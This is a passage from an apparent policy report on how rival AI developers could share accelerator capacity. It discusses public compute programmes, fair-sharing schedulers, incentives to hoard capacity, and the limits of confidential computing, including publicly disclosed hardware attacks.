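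The AI factories, which EuroHPC launched in late 2024, give companies a larger role. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with support for surrounding organisations, including start-ups and established industry. Nagar and Eaves see this as a test of whether public computing should serve only those who create public goods, such as open research, or also help private firms grow. The more the programme serves firms, the more often it will have to choose between competing companies.

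The regulation also lets private partners help buy machines. For supercomputers intended mainly for industry, the Union can pay up to 35 per cent of the purchase cost, and a consortium of private partners pays the rest. The planned AI gigafactories, much larger sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, would depend even more on private money. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed that the Union pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of their computing equipment and that the participating states at least match that contribution.

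If both public funders paid 17 per cent and computing time were divided in proportion to funding, they would control about a third of a gigafactory's time and private investors about two-thirds. On LUMI, public bodies decide who uses the machine, and companies apply to them. In a gigafactory, though, a company with its own AI products could be among the largest owners of computing time, and its competitors might have to ask it for access.

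### Following one job through the Open Science Grid

Members of the OSG computing grid share spare computing time but keep ownership of their machines. This is the simplest form of federated access. Physicists built the grid to help analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and in 2008 collider experiments used about 70 per cent of the grid's computing time. Each site belongs to a university or laboratory that bought its machines mainly for its own researchers.

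Suppose a biologist in Nebraska wants to compare 10,000 protein structures. She divides the work into 10,000 independent tasks, each needing one processor core for about two hours. She logs in to an access point, a server that accepts jobs for the grid, using an account tied to her university identity. She submits a short file that specifies her program, its input data and the memory it needs, and the access point queues all 10,000 tasks.

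When the OSG's central software detects waiting work, it sends small placeholder jobs to sites that might have room, rather than sending a user's tasks directly to another university. Each placeholder carries a signed digital token that identifies the group it belongs to.

A gateway at each site checks the token's signature and applies the site's own policy. A university might, for example, let physicists use any idle machine but limit biologists to 200 cores at night. The university can also cap how long outside work runs or exclude a group completely. If the gateway rejects a placeholder, the biologist's task stays in the queue until another site accepts a placeholder.

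An accepted placeholder joins the university's ordinary queue, usually behind local users. When a machine is free, the placeholder starts, checks the available memory and software, and reports them to the grid's matching service. The service then looks for a task that suits the machine and meets any conditions set by the user and the site. For example, the biologist may have asked for eight gigabytes of memory, and the site may accept only tasks that finish within four hours.

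The access point then sends her program and data to the machine. The program runs inside a software container that separates it from other work, and the results return to the access point. If the placeholder has time left, it can fetch another task, either hers or someone else's. She doesn't need an account in Wisconsin and may never know that her work ran there.

The Wisconsin administrators don't know much about her either. They rely on the OSG to admit only legitimate groups, on the people who run the access point to control its accounts, and on her university to confirm who she is. If one of her programs causes problems, they can ask the OSG to trace the user and, while they wait, block her group at the gateway.

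Suppose a Wisconsin chemist needs the machine. The university's scheduler stops the placeholder, and the biologist's task stops with it. When the access point loses contact with the task, it puts the task back in the queue for another site. The university doesn't have to give notice or a reason, and the biologist loses at most two hours of work on one core. To leave the grid altogether, a university can close its gateway and either let the remaining tasks finish or stop them.

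The same method would suit some AI work well. Suppose C divides its evaluation of 240,000 accelerator-hours into 60,000 tasks of four hours each and runs them across the whole pool of 10,000 accelerators. If A suddenly takes back its 6,000, the interrupted tasks will on average be half done, so C loses about 12,000 accelerator-hours, or 5 per cent of the job, while the other tasks continue. A training run across the same machines would stop, and C would have to restart it elsewhere from the last saved copy.

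One pool can also be part of another. According to Dahan and colleagues, NAIRR's catalogue includes at least 32 A100 GPUs from PATh, a partnership that includes the OSG. In principle, a university could keep its own policy at its gateway and still let researchers find its machines through a national programme. Garrido-Merchán lists such layered organisation among Ostrom's principles for large shared resources.

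### When the users are commercial rivals

Companies donate computing to NAIRR for academics to use, and they don't expect the same amount back. Free-riding matters less there because the government also pays and each company limits its pledge. A, B and C would each want a return on their accelerators. EuroHPC is the better model for them because its members know in advance how much computing time their money buys.

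NAIRR's openness is harder to copy in a pool shared by rivals. NAIRR's researchers intend to publish, so a public abstract does them little harm. But if C asked for 240,000 accelerator-hours next week to test a new model for dangerous abilities, A and B could guess that C was close to a release. On a NAIRR-style committee, A's and B's representatives would see C's request when it arrived. A neutral operator could receive the requests instead, but C would then have to trust the operator's staff.

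Gateways like the OSG's could remove the need for the committee. Each contributor writes its policy in advance and software applies it, so nobody at A has to read C's proposal. The software can check only what it can measure or what the user declares, so it can enforce a four-hour limit or a cap on accelerators but can't easily detect whether a job that C labels "evaluation" is really training.

Secrecy conflicts with control over how members use the machines. Anthropic could reserve its NAIRR donation for climate research because someone reads the proposals and the researchers publish what they find. If A wanted to ban C from training a more capable model on A's machines, it would need comparable evidence about C's work, which C would want to hide. Contributors that accept secret jobs may have to limit their rules to size, timing and duration, or let an outside assessor inspect the jobs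 for them.

The OSG also assumes that hosts have no use for what they might see. A site's administrators can generally inspect programs and data on their own machines, even inside a container. The biologist has little to fear from this if she will soon publish her results anyway. But C would be placing its weights on A's machines, and a copy could be worth billions of dollars to A. Unless the hardware can prevent A from reading the weights, this difference alone could rule out the OSG's method for unreleased models.

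When the Wisconsin scheduler evicts the biologist's task, she can reasonably assume that a colleague needed the machine, but C couldn't assume the same about A. If A took back 6,000 accelerators two days before C's launch, it might have an urgent job of its own or want to delay a competitor, and a rule that lets owners reclaim machines without giving a reason would allow either. The members could require a few hours' notice, repayment of lost time, or a record showing that A used the machines it reclaimed. Each requirement would make borrowing safer for C but lending less attractive to A.

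EuroHPC largely removes this risk because a state can't disconnect a supercomputer that the Joint Undertaking owns. But the Joint Undertaking doesn't compete with the machines' users. To copy this arrangement, A, B and C would have to transfer their accelerators to a separate body and agree on who controls it. Developers that already depend on their own clusters for training would probably contribute only what they could spare.

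A modest federated pool could still be useful. Suppose A accepts evaluation tasks of up to four hours between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., B refuses work from competitors, and C is willing to use A's machines to test a model whose weights it has already published. C has 60,000 four-hour tasks to run. Its own 1,000 accelerators can complete 6,000 a day, so it would need ten days alone. A's 6,000 accelerators could each complete two tasks a night, adding 12,000 a day, and C would finish in a little over three days.

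## How should capacity be divided when members can misstate their needs?

An operator can lend out a machine only when its owner doesn't need it, and often the only evidence of need is what the owner asks for. Members therefore have a reason to ask for too much. Computer scientists have designed sharing rules that make exaggeration pointless, and some data centres use them to divide machines among their own users. So far, the rules have been applied to rival developers only in models. Most of them also assume that each member cares only about how much computing it gets for itself, which may not be true of competitors.

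### Quotas and weighted shares

Under fixed quotas, A always has its own 6,000 accelerators, B its 3,000 and C its 1,000. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the quotas don't depend on requests. But if A wants 2,000 today, B wants 7,000 and C wants 4,000, A leaves 4,000 accelerators idle while B is 4,000 short and C is 3,000 short.

For *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. Its managers had split the cluster into 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. The GPUs used an average of 19.8 per cent of their computing capacity, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes to start, longer than most of them took to run. The quotas were monthly, but researchers submitted work in bursts lasting a few hours.

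Weighted max-min sharing puts the idle machines to use. Each member has a weight, which in this pool is its contribution (6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C). The operator raises everyone's allocation together in proportion to the weights, and stops raising a member's once it has what it asked for. In the formula from Princeton University's *L14 cluster scheduling*, each member gets the smaller of its request and its weight times a number *f*, which the operator chooses so that the allocations add up to the whole capacity.

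Here *f* is 2,000. A could have up to 12,000 but asked for only 2,000, so it gets 2,000. B and C divide the remaining 8,000 three to one, which gives B 6,000 and C 2,000. No accelerator is idle, and B and C each have twice their quota.

Exaggeration still doesn't help. If C asks for 10,000, it gets the same 2,000. If it asks for 1,500, it gets 1,500 and B gets the other 500. Each member can always get back at least what it contributed if it asks.

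### When jobs need more than accelerators

Jobs also need ordinary processors, memory and network capacity, in different mixtures. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF), by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), extends max-min sharing to several resources at once. A user's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

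"Dominant Resource Fairness" gives an example in which two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is a ninth of the processors and two-ninths of the memory, so memory is that user's dominant resource. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so that user's dominant resource is processors.

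The scheduler starts one task for each user, which brings their dominant shares to 2/9 and 3/9. The first user's share is lower, so it gets another task and rises to 4/9. The second user then gets its second task and rises to 6/9, and the first gets its third and also reaches 6/9. All nine processors are now busy, and 4 GB of memory is unused. The first user has three tasks running and the second has two. With half of the machine each, they could have run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.

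That comparison illustrates sharing incentive, the first of four properties that DRF satisfies. It means every member does at least as well in the pool as it would with its own portion of each resource. Strategyproofness means no member can get more useful capacity by misreporting its needs. Envy-freeness means no member would prefer another's allocation to its own, and Pareto efficiency means no member could gain without another losing. In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved that an extended version of DRF keeps all four properties when members contribute unequal amounts, as A, B and C do.

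The proofs assume that each member needs its resources in fixed proportions and that its tasks are divisible, so that half the machines do half the work. An evaluation made up of thousands of small tasks is close to divisible, but a training run may not be. If C wants 4,000 accelerators for a run that can't start with fewer, the 2,000 it gets are useless. Parkes and colleagues showed that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can guarantee Pareto efficiency, sharing incentive and strategyproofness together. The alternative they designed gives up strategyproofness.

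According to *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026), DRF is the theoretical basis for fair sharing in Kueue, a program used to queue jobs on shared clusters.

Less careful rules encourage cheating. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a talk by Ghodsi and colleagues, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time. To raise their utilisation, some users ran loops that did no useful work. A scheduler that only maximises utilisation has a similar weakness. If two users' tasks each need 1 processor and 2 GB of memory, one user can claim to need 2 processors per task, and the scheduler will favour that user because those tasks appear to use more of the machine.

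### Credits for lending

Max-min sharing doesn't account for past lending, so a member that lends for months gets no priority when it needs extra machines. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three members who each contribute one machine over three rounds. Two of them want two machines in every round, while the third wants none in the first two rounds and six in the last. All three want six in total, but under max-min sharing the first two get four each and the third gets one.

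Credit schemes keep a record of who lent what. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) guarantees each user a fixed fraction of its fair share and puts the rest into a common pool. Users earn credits for what they contribute, including any part of their guaranteed share that someone else borrows, and spend one credit for each unit they borrow. When requests exceed supply, the user with the most credits goes first. When supply exceeds requests, the scheduler borrows first from the user with the fewest credits, so that user can earn more.

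A test of Karma on a shared memory cache used the recorded demands of 100 customers of Snowflake, a database company. The fastest user's throughput was 7.8 times the slowest's with fixed quotas, 4.3 times with max-min sharing, and 1.8 times with Karma. Karma also reduced the gap between the median user and the slowest by a factor of about 2.4 compared with max-min sharing. Karma and max-min sharing both kept about 95 per cent of the memory in use.

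Those results may not carry over fully to accelerators. Karma reassigned memory every second in the test, which would be impractical for machines during a training run. Its proofs also cover only the version with no guaranteed share, while the test guaranteed half. Zahedi and Freeman simulated that half-guaranteed version with 50 members, using Google's records of processor requests from 2011. About 36 per cent of members got less than they would have had alone, although the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent.

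Their own scheme, LendRecoup, left nobody worse off. Each member may claim its contribution, plus any credits or minus any debts, before anyone can borrow more. In the three-machine example, the member that had waited gets all three machines in the last round, and each member finishes with a total of three.

In the developers' pool, repayment could be abrupt. Suppose A lends 4,000 accelerators for a day, 3,000 to B and 1,000 to C. If A wants all 10,000 the next day, LendRecoup gives them to A, and B and C get nothing. Repaying one day's borrowing would interrupt any training run they had under way. Karma's guaranteed half would leave B with at least 1,500 and C with at least 500, but A would be repaid more slowly. Developers would probably want a limit on how much of a debt a lender can collect in one day.

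Credits also make it possible again to gain by lying. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule that treats members alike can be Pareto efficient and strategyproof while also giving lenders this kind of priority. In their proof, a member hides a small need early on, earns credit for the machine it gives up, and finishes with 4.5 units instead of 4. To do this, it has to predict what the others will want later. In a three-way pool under Karma, a member that predicts wrongly can lose up to 60 per cent of its useful total. But three developers who follow each other's launches could predict each other's demand better than a hundred strangers could.

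### Getting borrowed accelerators back

Recent work on GPU clusters focuses on how to lend machines while leaving their owner enough capacity for its own jobs. In DeepShare, each member labels its jobs as guaranteed or best-effort. Guaranteed jobs count against the member's quota. Best-effort jobs run on spare capacity, and the scheduler can stop them when a guaranteed job needs the machines.

To decide whose jobs go first, the scheduler divides the number of guaranteed GPUs a member has by its quota or its current guaranteed demand, whichever is smaller. If A has 3,000 GPUs and asks for 6,000, its score is 0.5. If C has 900 and asks for 5,000, the scheduler measures it against its quota of 1,000, so its score is 0.9, the same as if it had asked for only 1,000. A's jobs go first because its score is lower.

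In simulations based on about 27,000 real jobs, DeepShare raised average GPU utilisation to 70.6 per cent, 29.5 per cent higher than the strongest comparable scheduler achieved. On a 16-GPU cluster, it cut average job completion time by 34 per cent. Some of the improvement comes from running two jobs on the same chip, which rival developers might refuse to do in order to protect their secrets.

Simpler methods, such as serving jobs in order of arrival or running the shortest first, do worse. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) reports a test of 1,000 AI jobs on 64 GPUs in which such methods achieved only 45 to 67 per cent utilisation and left as many as 156 jobs waiting for more than half an hour.

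DeepShare prevents a member from gaining priority by claiming more than its quota, but a member can still claim its whole quota and use only part of it.

### When a member wants its rivals to have less

If A needs only 2,000 accelerators, strategyproofness ensures that it can't get more useful computing by claiming 6,000. But it doesn't ensure that A loses anything by overclaiming. A may even benefit, because its rivals B and C can't use the accelerators it holds idle.

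| Member | Needs | Gets if A is honest | Gets if A claims 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000, with 4,000 idle |
| B | 7,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

B and C each lose half of their computing, which is 72,000 accelerator-hours a day for B and 24,000 for C. C's evaluation of 240,000 accelerator-hours would take ten days instead of five. A runs the same work as before, but its share of the computing actually used rises from a fifth to a third.

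B and C still have the machines they contributed, so the sharing incentive holds. A could argue that it owes them nothing more, since it could have kept its 6,000 accelerators out of the pool. But A expects to borrow from B and C when it is busy, and they have little reason to lend to a member that never lends to them. A is in a stronger position than C because it has more machines to withhold and less need to borrow.

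Vuppalapati and colleagues exclude this behaviour by assuming that users may lie to get more for themselves but are "not adversarial", meaning they don't lie just to hurt others. They did test users who always claimed at least their fair share, as A does here. When every user did this, nobody lent anything and Karma worked no better than fixed quotas. Users who switched to honest requests met between 1.17 and 1.6 times as much of their own demand as before. This gives users a good reason to be honest if they care only about meeting their own demand.

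Credits also discourage a rival from hoarding, because each day that A hoards, it gives up the right to borrow 4,000 accelerators on a later day. If B and C would have later given up as much computing as they borrowed, A's hoarding doesn't reduce the total they get over time. A still has a motive to hoard if it never expects to need more than 6,000 accelerators, if it doubts that the pool will last long enough for it to use its credits, or if the timing matters. For example, delaying C's tests in the week before a launch could be worth more to A than any number of credits.

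Another group of schemes protects members even from others who act out of spite. In *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025), each member gets a budget of tokens in proportion to its fair share, and in each round one bidder wins the whole resource. The winner spends more tokens when more members bid, and a member that runs out can't bid again. If A bid every day to keep C out, it would use up its tokens.

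The scheme guarantees a member about 62.5 per cent of its ideal utility, whatever the others do, provided it bids only when the resource is worth most to it. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) defines ideal utility as the most value a member could get on average from its fair share of the rounds. For C, with a tenth of the pool, that would mean having all 10,000 accelerators on the ten days out of a hundred when it values them most. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that guaranteed half. These guarantees are averages over many rounds, so C could still lose the week it most wanted.

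### Checks, charges and reserved time

The simplest remedy is to check whether a member is using what it claimed, and to release machines that stay idle. The search company's experience suggests that A could respond by running pointless calculations on the 4,000 spare accelerators, at little cost beyond the electricity. An operator might not be able to tell these calculations from real work, since Reuel and colleagues list classifying and verifying computing workloads as open problems. Closer inspection would also reveal more about A's real work.

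Members who aren't hoarding can also fail a usage check. The university researchers in Wang and colleagues' study weren't trying to deny anyone capacity, yet their GPUs averaged under 20 per cent utilisation. A developer may leave machines idle for a few hours because a large run is about to start. The operator could allow a fixed grace period, but hoarders could use it too.

Charges would make a member pay for the harm it causes by misstating its needs. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (2016) proposes that people who want to reserve a resource bid the penalty they would pay if they didn't use it. Someone who is sure to use the resource can safely offer a large penalty, so under the paper's assumptions it tends to go to reliable users. A hoarder that can fake its usage could also offer a large penalty, because it would never have to pay.

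The size of the charge also matters. Suppose A pays $5 for each idle accelerator-hour, roughly the hourly rate Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX per GPU. Leaving 4,000 accelerators idle would cost A $480,000 a day, or $14.4 million over 30 days. Anthropic's monthly rent to SpaceX will be more than 200 times that amount. If A believes a month's delay to B's next model is worth more than $14.4 million, it will pay the charge. The money could go to B and C as compensation, but it would help them only if they could rent other machines.

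A charge on everything a member claims, whether or not the machines are busy, would be harder to avoid because running pointless calculations wouldn't reduce it. LendRecoup already works this way in effect, since A earns no credits on accelerators it holds, even if they are running at full speed. Honest members would also pay a cash charge of this kind on their useful work, so the pool would have to return the money in proportion to contributions. A member that claimed exactly its own share would then pay nothing overall, and A would pay nothing for hoarding its own 6,000 accelerators unless the others claimed less than their shares.

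Safety tests may deserve separate protection, because a hoarder could otherwise delay them. Suppose each member sets aside 5 per cent of its accelerators for testing: 300 from A, 150 from B and 50 from C. Wang and colleagues designed DeepShare for ordinary training jobs, but its two classes would suit this reserve of 500. Tests would have guaranteed access, and other jobs could borrow the machines until a test needed them. Even if A hoarded the rest of its accelerators, C could combine the reserve with its own remaining 950 and finish its evaluation in about seven days instead of ten.

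A could still fill the reserve with long tests of its own, or with other work it labelled as testing. An equal daily allowance would limit the damage. Each member would be guaranteed 4,000 accelerator-hours a day, and anyone with tests waiting could use the hours the others left unused. If A and B used their full allowances every day, C's evaluation would take about nine days.

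## Can a developer keep its work secret on shared hardware?

The checks that stop members from hoarding machines can also expose what they are working on. Current AI servers can hide a job's contents from the operator's software, often with a slowdown of only a few per cent. They can't reliably hide the contents from an operator who tampers with the server, and they don't hide when the job ran or how much computing it used.

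### What a member has to protect

| Secret | How a rival could use it | Who could most easily get it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model or build on it | The operator, or an intruder on its machines |
| Training data | Train its own model on it | The operator or an intruder, during training |
| Code | Copy the model's design or training method | The operator, an intruder, or an assessor who inspects the job |
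| Test sets | Train a model on the answers | The developer of the model under test |
| Results | Learn the model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities | The assessor or the operator |
| Plans | Time its own launch | The operator |

An evaluation puts fewer of these secrets at risk than a training run. It needs the weights and the test questions on the shared machine, while training also needs the data and the code that turns data into a model. In federated learning, though, members keep their data on their own machines and exchange only updates to the model. Some secrets also stay valuable longer than others. A release date loses its value on release day, but a rival that copies the weights can use them for years.

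The operator is the hardest party to keep out because it controls both the host software and the building. Other tenants can usually reach a job only through hardware they share with it. Assessors need some access to do their work, so members have to limit what assessors can see. An intruder could gain the same access as any of these parties, for example by stealing an administrator's password. Protection against a dishonest operator therefore also helps when an honest operator is hacked.

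### Separate sites, machines or chips

Giving a tenant more hardware to itself leaves its neighbours fewer ways to spy on it, but is likely to leave more capacity idle.

A tenant with its own site, as Anthropic appears to have at Colossus 1, shares little except the landlord, the power supply and the outside network lines. But nobody else can easily use its spare machines. If C kept its 1,000 accelerators on a separate site and used 60 per cent of them on average, 9,600 accelerator-hours would sit unused each day.

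Tenants with separate machines in one building still share staff, storage and network switches. The operator can give a spare machine to whoever needs one next, so the waste comes mainly from jobs that are smaller than a machine. Suppose an assessor runs 100 tests at once, each needing two GPUs, on servers with eight GPUs each. If every test gets its own server, 600 of the 800 GPUs sit idle. Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Hopper, had this drawback because the operator had to give one tenant the whole connected group of GPUs to protect a job that used several.

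Nvidia's newer B300 servers let tenants divide a machine. Yin and Wang (2026) report a test in *The Serialized Bridge* in which two tenants each held two of a server's eight GPUs and could see only their own. The operator can create groups of one, two, four or eight, so the assessor's 100 tests would fit on 25 servers with no GPU idle. A test that needs five GPUs would still take up eight. The tenants also have to trust the operator's software, which sets up the connections between GPUs, because they can't yet verify it or the routes it has programmed.

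Sharing a single chip would waste the least capacity but separate the jobs least. Jobs on one chip compete for its caches, the small stores of recently used data, and the pattern of use can reveal something about each job. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research by the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA, and Google on Intel's ordinary processors. The researchers claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a protected job by observing caches and timing. Intel replied that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

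### How confidential computing hides a job from its host

Confidential computing isolates code and data from the machine's operator while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the protections on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Suppose C wants to test an unreleased model on such a server in A's data centre.

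C first encrypts the weights on its own premises and copies the encrypted file to A's storage. A can't use the file without the key.

A's software then starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that A's operating system never holds. The GPUs start in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts traffic among the GPUs and between them and the processor. According to Yin and Wang, each GPU blocks outside access to its own memory instead of encrypting every byte, which helps it work at almost full speed.

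Before C sends the key, it asks for attestation, which consists of signed reports from the chips on what they are running. The processor's report includes a fingerprint of the software it loaded at launch. The GPUs' reports confirm that the GPUs are genuine and in protected mode. C checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, and that the fingerprint matches the program it approved. If A had altered the program to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint would be different and C would not send the key.

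If everything matches, C sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. The program decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPUs and runs the test. It then encrypts the scores so that only C or its assessor can read them, and sends them out through A's network. A sees the size of the file and when it left.

C still has to trust Intel and Nvidia, because the whole check relies on their signatures. It also has to trust its own program. If a mistake in the code sent the weights to an unencrypted log, the fingerprint would still match.

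Attestation may also leave C unsure which server it is talking to. A common protocol checks a server's software but not its location, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An attacker could let C verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affected products in use, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

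The protection also doesn't guarantee that C's job will run, so A could switch off C's model even if it couldn't read it. Google reviewed the security of TDX, the Intel technology that creates these virtual machines, and pointed out that TDX doesn't aim to guarantee availability because a host can deny a job the resources it needs.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on the same B200 server with the protection on and off.

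| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, standard software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Answering prompts, tuned software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Answering prompts, tuned software | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering prompts, tuned software | 8 | About 3% |
| Giving short answers, tuned software | 8 | About 14% |
| Training | 8 | 10 to 13% |

Most of the single-GPU loss comes from delays between the processor and the GPU, since calculation inside the GPU barely slows down. In one test, each command from the processor took about 12 microseconds longer, and the software sent about 185 commands for each step in which the model added a word or part of a word to its answers. These delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5. Tuned software bundles the commands and lets the GPU keep working while results travel back.

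When a job uses several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts what they send each other. This slows reading a prompt more than writing an answer, so the percentage slowdown shrinks as answers get longer. C would probably lose less speed testing its model on long programming tasks than on thousands of short multiple-choice questions.

Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent on B300 GPUs when models were generating text continuously on standard software. For one model, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss. With the same software on a slower Nvidia chip, the loss was only about 10 per cent, because a fixed delay matters less when the rest of the work takes longer. Faster chips could therefore lose more unless their makers also speed up the protected connection.

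Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and all four researchers work for confidential computing companies. But the two studies agree that protection slows calculation only a little and data transfer a lot.

Tuning would make a large difference to the pool. If C's evaluation took 24 hours on all 10,000 accelerators, a 3 per cent loss would add about 45 minutes, while a 39 per cent loss would add more than 15 hours. Loading the model also takes time. The weights of OpenAI's published model GPT-OSS-120B fill 59 gibibytes, and Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load them onto a protected GPU with the default software, which is about 2 per cent of a four-hour task. Their improved loader took 8.4 seconds.

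Training is a harder case. Both studies used single servers, whereas a frontier training run can use thousands. According to Asad and Grunseid, the protected mode blocks the direct path between GPUs in different servers, so data must pass through both servers' processors. They didn't measure the resulting delay, but in their tests the protected path from processor to GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes a second. In Yin and Wang's tests, two protected GPUs within one server exchanged 510 gigabytes a second.

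At the single-server rate, a 90-day training run would take nine to twelve days longer, and the delay could be far greater across many servers. A new hardware standard called TDISP is meant to restore the direct path, but the hardware and drivers it needs weren't yet available for the server that Asad and Grunseid tested.

### How researchers have defeated the protection

In 2025 researchers disclosed several attacks on confidential computing that need physical access to the server. The most important for AI is TEE.fail, which extracts secrets by observing encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. The earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works against recent Intel and AMD systems. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on those systems. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation",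 so C could accept a false report as proof.

The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install a circuit board that costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. On Intel's system, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation. The effect on AMD's system was more limited.

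Another 2026 attack, Fabricked, needs no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates, and C would need to check that A had installed them before sending any weights.

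Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of the type it describes are outside the scope of what its technology protects against. Intel says its standard memory-protection setting offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and suggests that a stronger setting can provide additional protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope and rules out mitigations. AMD has sometimes gone beyond its stated scope, however. It released fixes for a separate flaw that required physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

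A lasting fix for TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changes to the processor's memory encryption, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for those changes as unrealistic. Intel once sold a consumer version of its technology that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because it was slow.

When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. That may reassure an ordinary cloud customer, whose most likely attacker would be a rogue employee the cloud company has good reason to stop. C's position is worse because A competes with it, owns the servers and decides who enters the building. A would still risk a lawsuit and the end of the pool if caught tampering, but C may not want to rely on that deterrent if its weights are worth billions of dollars.

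C could ask for locked cages, cameras and its own guards, or insist that a neutral company run the site. *TEE Anchor* proposes supplementing the chips' own reports with an organisation's assurance about who controls the machines, though in this pool that organisation couldn't be A.

### What an operator can learn without reading the job

Encryption doesn't hide workload metadata from A. A's software still starts each virtual machine and assigns its GPUs, and A still pays the electricity bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that, without reading a customer's code or data, cloud companies already have enough information to develop ways to classify a job as large-scale training or inference and estimate how much computing it used.

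Power use is one clue to what a developer is running. In Asad and Grunseid's unprotected runs, a GPU drew about 960 watts while training one model and 577 to 728 watts while answering prompts with another. They weren't testing whether an operator could tell training from answering prompts, and a different model or workload could narrow the gap. But an operator could combine power readings with network traffic, the number of GPUs and the length of the job.

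The size of a training run is then a matter of multiplication. Suppose B trains a model on 3,000 of A's accelerators for 60 days, which is 4.32 million accelerator-hours. The protected B200s in Asad and Grunseid's training test each performed about 550 trillion operations a second. At that rate B's run would total:

3,000 accelerators × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations

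A could compare the total with estimates for earlier models to judge how ambitious the new one is. When the power drops at the end of the 60 days, A can guess that B has finished training and start preparing for a launch. Repeated drops before then might mean that the run keeps failing.

B could hide the end of the run by keeping the machines busy with meaningless work. Doing this for 30 days would use 2.16 million accelerator-hours, worth $10.8 million at $5 an hour, and about two gigawatt-hours of electricity for the GPUs alone. No other member could borrow the machines during that time. If everyone did this, the pool would have no spare capacity to share.

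Cheaper methods hide less information. Members could book machines in fixed 30-day blocks, so that a rival who saw a two-block booking would know only that the run took more than 30 days and no more than 60. A neutral operator could keep the detailed records and publish only monthly totals, though its staff would need rules against sharing the details or taking a job with a member.

### How much the operator needs to know

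A developer can't hide everything from the pool's operator, because someone has to enforce the pool's rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines a similar problem between countries, which it calls the transparency-security tradeoff. A country may have to reveal information to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and may believe that doing so makes it less secure. A developer faces the same choice when it has to prove to a rival that it is following the pool's rules.

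How much C has to reveal depends on how the members write the rule. A can enforce limits on size and time without reading a job, as the OSG's gateways do, but C could evade a ban on training by disguising a training job. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. They also say that an operator can't tell what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

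A few measurable limits together can still come close to such a ban. Suppose A wants C to test models on its machines but not train them. Without opening C's files, A could limit each task to four hours, erase the machine afterwards and let no more than one gigabyte leave. Test scores would fit within that limit but the full weights of a large model wouldn't, so C couldn't save a newly trained model and continue training it in the next task. C might still get small model updates out, and a test that records everything an AI agent did could exceed the limit.

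### Proving one fact about a job

Some researchers want to let a developer prove a chosen fact about a job, such as that it was an evaluation, without revealing anything else about it.

Attestation could support a simple version of this. Suppose A, C and an assessor inspect a testing program that can run a model and report scores but can't change the weights or send them out. They agree on its fingerprint, and A accepts only jobs whose attestation reports contain it. A then knows the job is an evaluation without seeing the model. The assessor's questions could also stay encrypted so that C can't see them.

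Some of the hardware for this has worked on a small scale. Yin and Wang started two protected tenants on one server, each with four GPUs, and the GPUs passed attestation for both. But an approved program has to be narrow. Many tests of AI agents let the model write and run its own code, and C could use that freedom to start a training job inside the test.

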